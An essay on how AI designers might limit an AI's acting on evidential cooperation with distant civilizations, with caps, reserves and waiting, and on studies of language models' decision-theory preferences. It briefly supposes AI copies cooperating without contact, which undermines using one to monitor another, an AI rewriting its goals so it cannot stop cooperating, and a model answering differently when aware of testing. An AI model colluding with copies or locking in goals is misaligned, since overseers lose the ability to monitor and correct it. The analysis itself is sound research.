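An AI that takes ECL seriously can give distant civilizations only part of what ECL would justify. Its designers can influence how it comes to cooperate, how much it may give and when it may start. Most restrictions reduce both the loss if ECL is mistaken and the gain if it is sound.

In the earlier example, an AI with 1,000 units of resources gave up 400 and could expect 600 in return. Suppose the 40 most useful of those 400 units would each produce 5 units of value for distant agents, or 200 in total, and the other 360 would produce 400 between them. If similar AIs have the same options and adopt the same design, the possible designs compare as follows.

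| Design | Change if ECL fails | Change if ECL works | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A built-in compromise goal, with 400 units spent | −400, with no reason to stop | +200 | 67% |
| The AI works out ECL for itself and stops if it finds a flaw | Between 0 and −400 | +200 | 67% at most |
| The AI gives only its 40 most useful units | −40 | +160 | 20% |
| The AI gives at most 100 units, the most useful first | −100 | +167 | 38% |
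| The AI waits until it knows more | 0 | Between 0 and +200 | None |

### Building the compromise in, or letting the AI find it

Oesterheld describes how designers could build the compromise into an AI's goals. The AI would look for cooperators in its model of the universe, work out what they want for distant places, and combine those wishes into a single goal. He thinks this would be roughly as hard to specify as human goals. He suspects that cooperators form a simpler category than humans, so they might be easier to pick out.

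If ECL doesn't work, he considers this design "much worse than simply implementing our own values". The AI's goals would not favor the people who built it. In a universe without aliens, it would serve only the few people on Earth who accept ECL.

The alternative is to give the AI human goals and try to make sure that it reasons well about decision theory. If its designers have misunderstood what the compromise should be, the AI can still find the right one. If it discovers that ECL is mistaken, it still has human goals. If it never thinks of ECL, cannot infer that unobservable places exist, or doesn't care about them, it misses the gains from cooperation but loses nothing it already had.

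Oesterheld argues that an AI's original goals matter even if every cooperating AI ends up serving the same compromise, because those goals help determine the compromise. If a thousand equally powerful civilizations cooperate, each determines a thousandth of what a thousand AIs pursue, which gives it as much total influence as it would have had over its own AI alone.

Letting an AI work out ECL for itself protects people only from errors that the AI can detect, and only while it can still change its mind. An AI might rewrite its goals so that it could never stop cooperating, which would give it the same built-in compromise that its designers avoided.

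### Helping where it costs little

Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), thinks that calculating the full compromise for every decision would take too much effort and produce unreliable answers. He recommends rules of thumb, which he calls cooperation heuristics. One is to help other cooperators considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and not to harm them for comparatively small gains. He thinks this rule is unlikely to go wrong and would suit even people who reject ECL.

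In the example, an AI that followed this rule would give the best 40 units and keep the other 360. It would get four fifths of the possible gain while risking a tenth of the possible loss. Giving the other 360 units would add 40 to the gain, so it would be worthwhile only if ECL were more than 90% likely to work.

An AI can also limit its loss by choosing projects that its own values favor. Gloor imagines two groups of four value systems, with each group working on a different priority that its members share. Suppose a project produces 0.8 units of value, by the AI's own standards, for each unit the AI gives up to work on it. If the AI gives up 400 units and no one reciprocates, it loses only 80, because the project is still worth 320 to it.

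Sometimes an AI could do far more for others through work that is useless or even harmful by its own values. Before doing such work, it would need much more confidence that ECL works and that its partners will do their part. Gloor describes people with unusual values who support a popular project that does nothing for them, because they trust others to be equally diligent and help them in turn. He considers their reasoning sound in theory but risky. If they are careless in choosing what to support, they have no reason to expect that others will be careful.

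The rule of helping only when it takes few resources has the opposite weakness, because agents that follow it will rarely help value systems that are hard to serve, which may include the AI's own.

### Caps and reserved shares

Even gifts that each use few resources can add up to a large loss, so designers might also limit the total. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses such limits for deals that people or states might make before or early in a period of very rapid AI progress. These parties can negotiate with each other, but they too would be making large, lasting commitments before understanding them well. One of the paper's suggestions is that nobody should be able to stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.

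For an AI, the cap would have to cover everything it ever gives. If it gave away 10% of its remaining resources every year, it would have only about 35% left after ten years.

A cap on how much the AI gives away would limit the loss if the AI has made a mistake it cannot see. It would do so whichever argument the AI wrongly accepted, including a wager on a tiny probability. No particular cap looks right if each star system is worth as much as the last, because whatever justifies giving away the first also justifies giving away the thousandth. A cap is also safer to build in than a compromise goal. If ECL is sound, an unnecessary cap only forgoes gains, whereas a compromise goal adopted by mistake keeps using up resources.

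A cap alone doesn't protect people, because the 10% could include the one star system where everyone lives. Designers would also have to specify which resources the AI may never give away. They would need this reserve even if ECL is true, since a trade that is beneficial overall can still sacrifice people's local interests.

Forethought also suggests that the parties to a deal could agree to cancel it if a future AI model decides that they misjudged it, given what they could have known at the time. Losing out would not be enough reason to cancel. In the cake machine example, the agent who learns that her machine makes vanilla has only been unlucky. If bad luck were a reason to cancel, the deal would have been worth nothing to either side beforehand. An AI that discovers that its choices were never evidence about anyone else's has found a real mistake and should stop cooperating. But it might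 be tempted to treat bad luck as a mistake, and agents that reason like it would be tempted too.

Another safeguard is to make agreements in stages. For example, a first agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the countries that signed it didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But by the time of the review, one side may have become much stronger and can demand better terms. An AI that regularly reconsidered ECL might likewise discover that it was better placed than most of its partners, and so stop cooperating.

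### Waiting to learn more

Finnveden thinks future decision-makers will be better placed to act on ECL than people are now, because they will know much more about which values exist elsewhere and will be deciding directly what to do with the universe. Waiting also loses few resources, since Toby Ord calculates that only a tiny part of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year.

Suppose an AI thinks ECL has a 50% chance of working. If it gives 400 units now, it gets 600 back if ECL works and nothing if it doesn't, for an average loss of 100. If it could first find out whether ECL works, it would give only if it does, for an average gain of 100. Waiting to find out would therefore be worth 200 units more than giving now and 100 more than never giving.

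But some deals are possible only while the parties are uncertain. Nobody can insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened. Forethought imagines that the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining 10,000 units of resources and leaving the other with 1. Each side's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. For each country, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather agree now to take 5,000 each.

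The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets just enough to be indifferent between the deal and the gamble. The surplus shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict.

| Chance that the leading side wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Suppose the odds are even today, and tomorrow's news will raise one country's chance of winning to 90%. Waiting for the news reduces the surplus by 3,784 units, whichever country it favors. Forethought proves that in this model, the expected surplus never rises with time, whatever the starting odds.

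Knowledge can undermine ECL in a similar way if an AI learns that its position is worse than average, like the agent whose machine makes vanilla, or learns what other agents have chosen. Finnveden points out that followers of EDT can influence only things they haven't yet learned about, so learning more can reduce their power. He adds that information can do harm under every decision theory formalized so far. Oesterheld warns that without a prior commitment to cooperate, even studying whether a compromise would benefit the researcher can be harmful.

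Waiting for research to settle whether ECL works is less valuable if the research might destroy the deal. Suppose the AI is 90% confident that ECL works. Giving now is worth 0.9 × 600 − 400 = 140 units on average. Waiting for a definite answer would be worth 0.9 × 200 = 180 units if the AI could still cooperate afterwards. If the research has more than a 22% chance of destroying the deal, the AI does better to give now. At 50% confidence, giving now has an expected loss, so waiting is better even if the research might destroy the deal.

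An AI could begin with safer questions, such as whether correlation is a reason to act or how large the universe is, because it can study these without learning what its partners have done. It could leave surveys of other civilizations until later. However, the two kinds of research would be hard to separate. For example, an AI that ran simulations to find out whether agents with different values make similar choices would also learn how many of them cooperate.

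An AI could try to preserve the deal by binding itself in advance to the policy that looked best before it learned more. It would then make an irreversible choice when it understood the subject least, which is also the danger in a commitment race. Forethought mentions that in the 1990s the Russian government gave all its citizens vouchers that each represented a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation, knew little about shares, and sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums.

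Keeping early AI systems away from these questions until both they and people understand more, as Finnveden suggests, could help avoid such haste. By contrast, Chi proposed making AIs aware of ECL early. Finnveden's caution seems better, because Chi wasn't sure that early awareness was urgent and a binding commitment could do permanent harm. But it may be too late to keep language models away from decision theory, because the best ones already know a great deal about it.

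### What language models know and prefer

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions, now called DTBench, about problems like Newcomb's. According to the research group Epoch AI, it contains 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Random guessing would get 40% of the first group right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was getting 98% right by August 2026.

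The 2024 research found that models that understood decision theory better tended to agree more with EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reports the same pattern in newer Claude models. Their understanding of decision theory and their agreement with EDT both rose when they used more computation on each answer.

Mythos 5 seems to favor functional decision theory (FDT) over EDT. In 102 answers, it explicitly worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same answer, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT recommended the same answer as CDT instead, and it gave that answer in 10.

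One of these problems is a version of the termite letter that involves a possible scandal and a demand for $100 million. Mythos 5 refused to pay, as FDT and CDT recommend. A model with this preference might still accept ECL, since FDT can also support cooperation between similar agents, but it might be harder to exploit with such demands.

These answers may not predict what a model would do with real resources. Mythos 5 recognized the scandal problem from a paper on FDT and noted which answer the paper gives as correct. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected its choices.

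Training could also change these preferences. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning favors CDT because it strengthens actions that cause high rewards. When copies of a model play prisoner's dilemmas against one another, those that defect score higher than those that cooperate when facing the same opponents, so training reinforces defection. After researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 this way, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. The games were much simpler than ordinary training, so the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown.

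A preference for EDT also has risks. Anthropic notes that models with this preference might cooperate with one another without any contact, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another.

### How models respond to similarity

ECL also depends on how an AI responds to evidence that another agent resembles it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten choices at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

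Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

In their written reasoning, the models mainly tried to maximize their own payoffs and rarely mentioned the two players' combined welfare, which suggests that most of this cooperation was not generosity. They made superrational arguments more often as similarity rose.

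Kundu and colleagues found that some models gave too much weight to similarity scores. It made little difference which test the score came from, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. When models read another model's reasoning and rated its similarity to their own, their ratings were consistently high. An AI that made these mistakes might give resources to distant agents because of a resemblance that is not evidence about their choices.

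Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues prove a related result about groups that settle on a shared choice from which no player wants to deviate, given how likely the others are to deviate too. If that likelihood is b and there are n players, the choice can be worse for each player than the best shared choice by at most

payoff range × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

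where the payoff range is the gap between a player's best and worst possible results. If b is 95%, the limit is 5% of the range for two players, but over 99% for 101 players. The formula gives only a maximum, so large groups can still do well, but similarity alone guarantees them almost nothing.

### Knowing a theory and judging an argument

An AI that worked out ECL for itself would have to decide whether the disputed premises are true, which is harder than knowing what each decision theory recommends. Cooper and colleagues test this kind of judgment by comparing models' ratings of how good objections are with experts' ratings. The test uses 1,461 objections to 560 short texts on topics such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. In August 2026 the best models were well below the highest score the researchers thought possible, but the researchers loosely estimated that models would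 start to approach it within about a year.

By contrast, models already score close to the maximum on the DTBench questions that have correct answers. Cooper and colleagues point out that training depends heavily on abundant data and reliable feedback, so models are typically worse at tasks whose results nobody can check by experiment or proof.

Models can therefore work out exactly what EDT recommends and still judge poorly whether their choices are evidence about an alien's. Until models' judgment improves, designers have reason both to let an AI reject ECL and to cap what it may give, rather than rely on it to notice its own mistakes.
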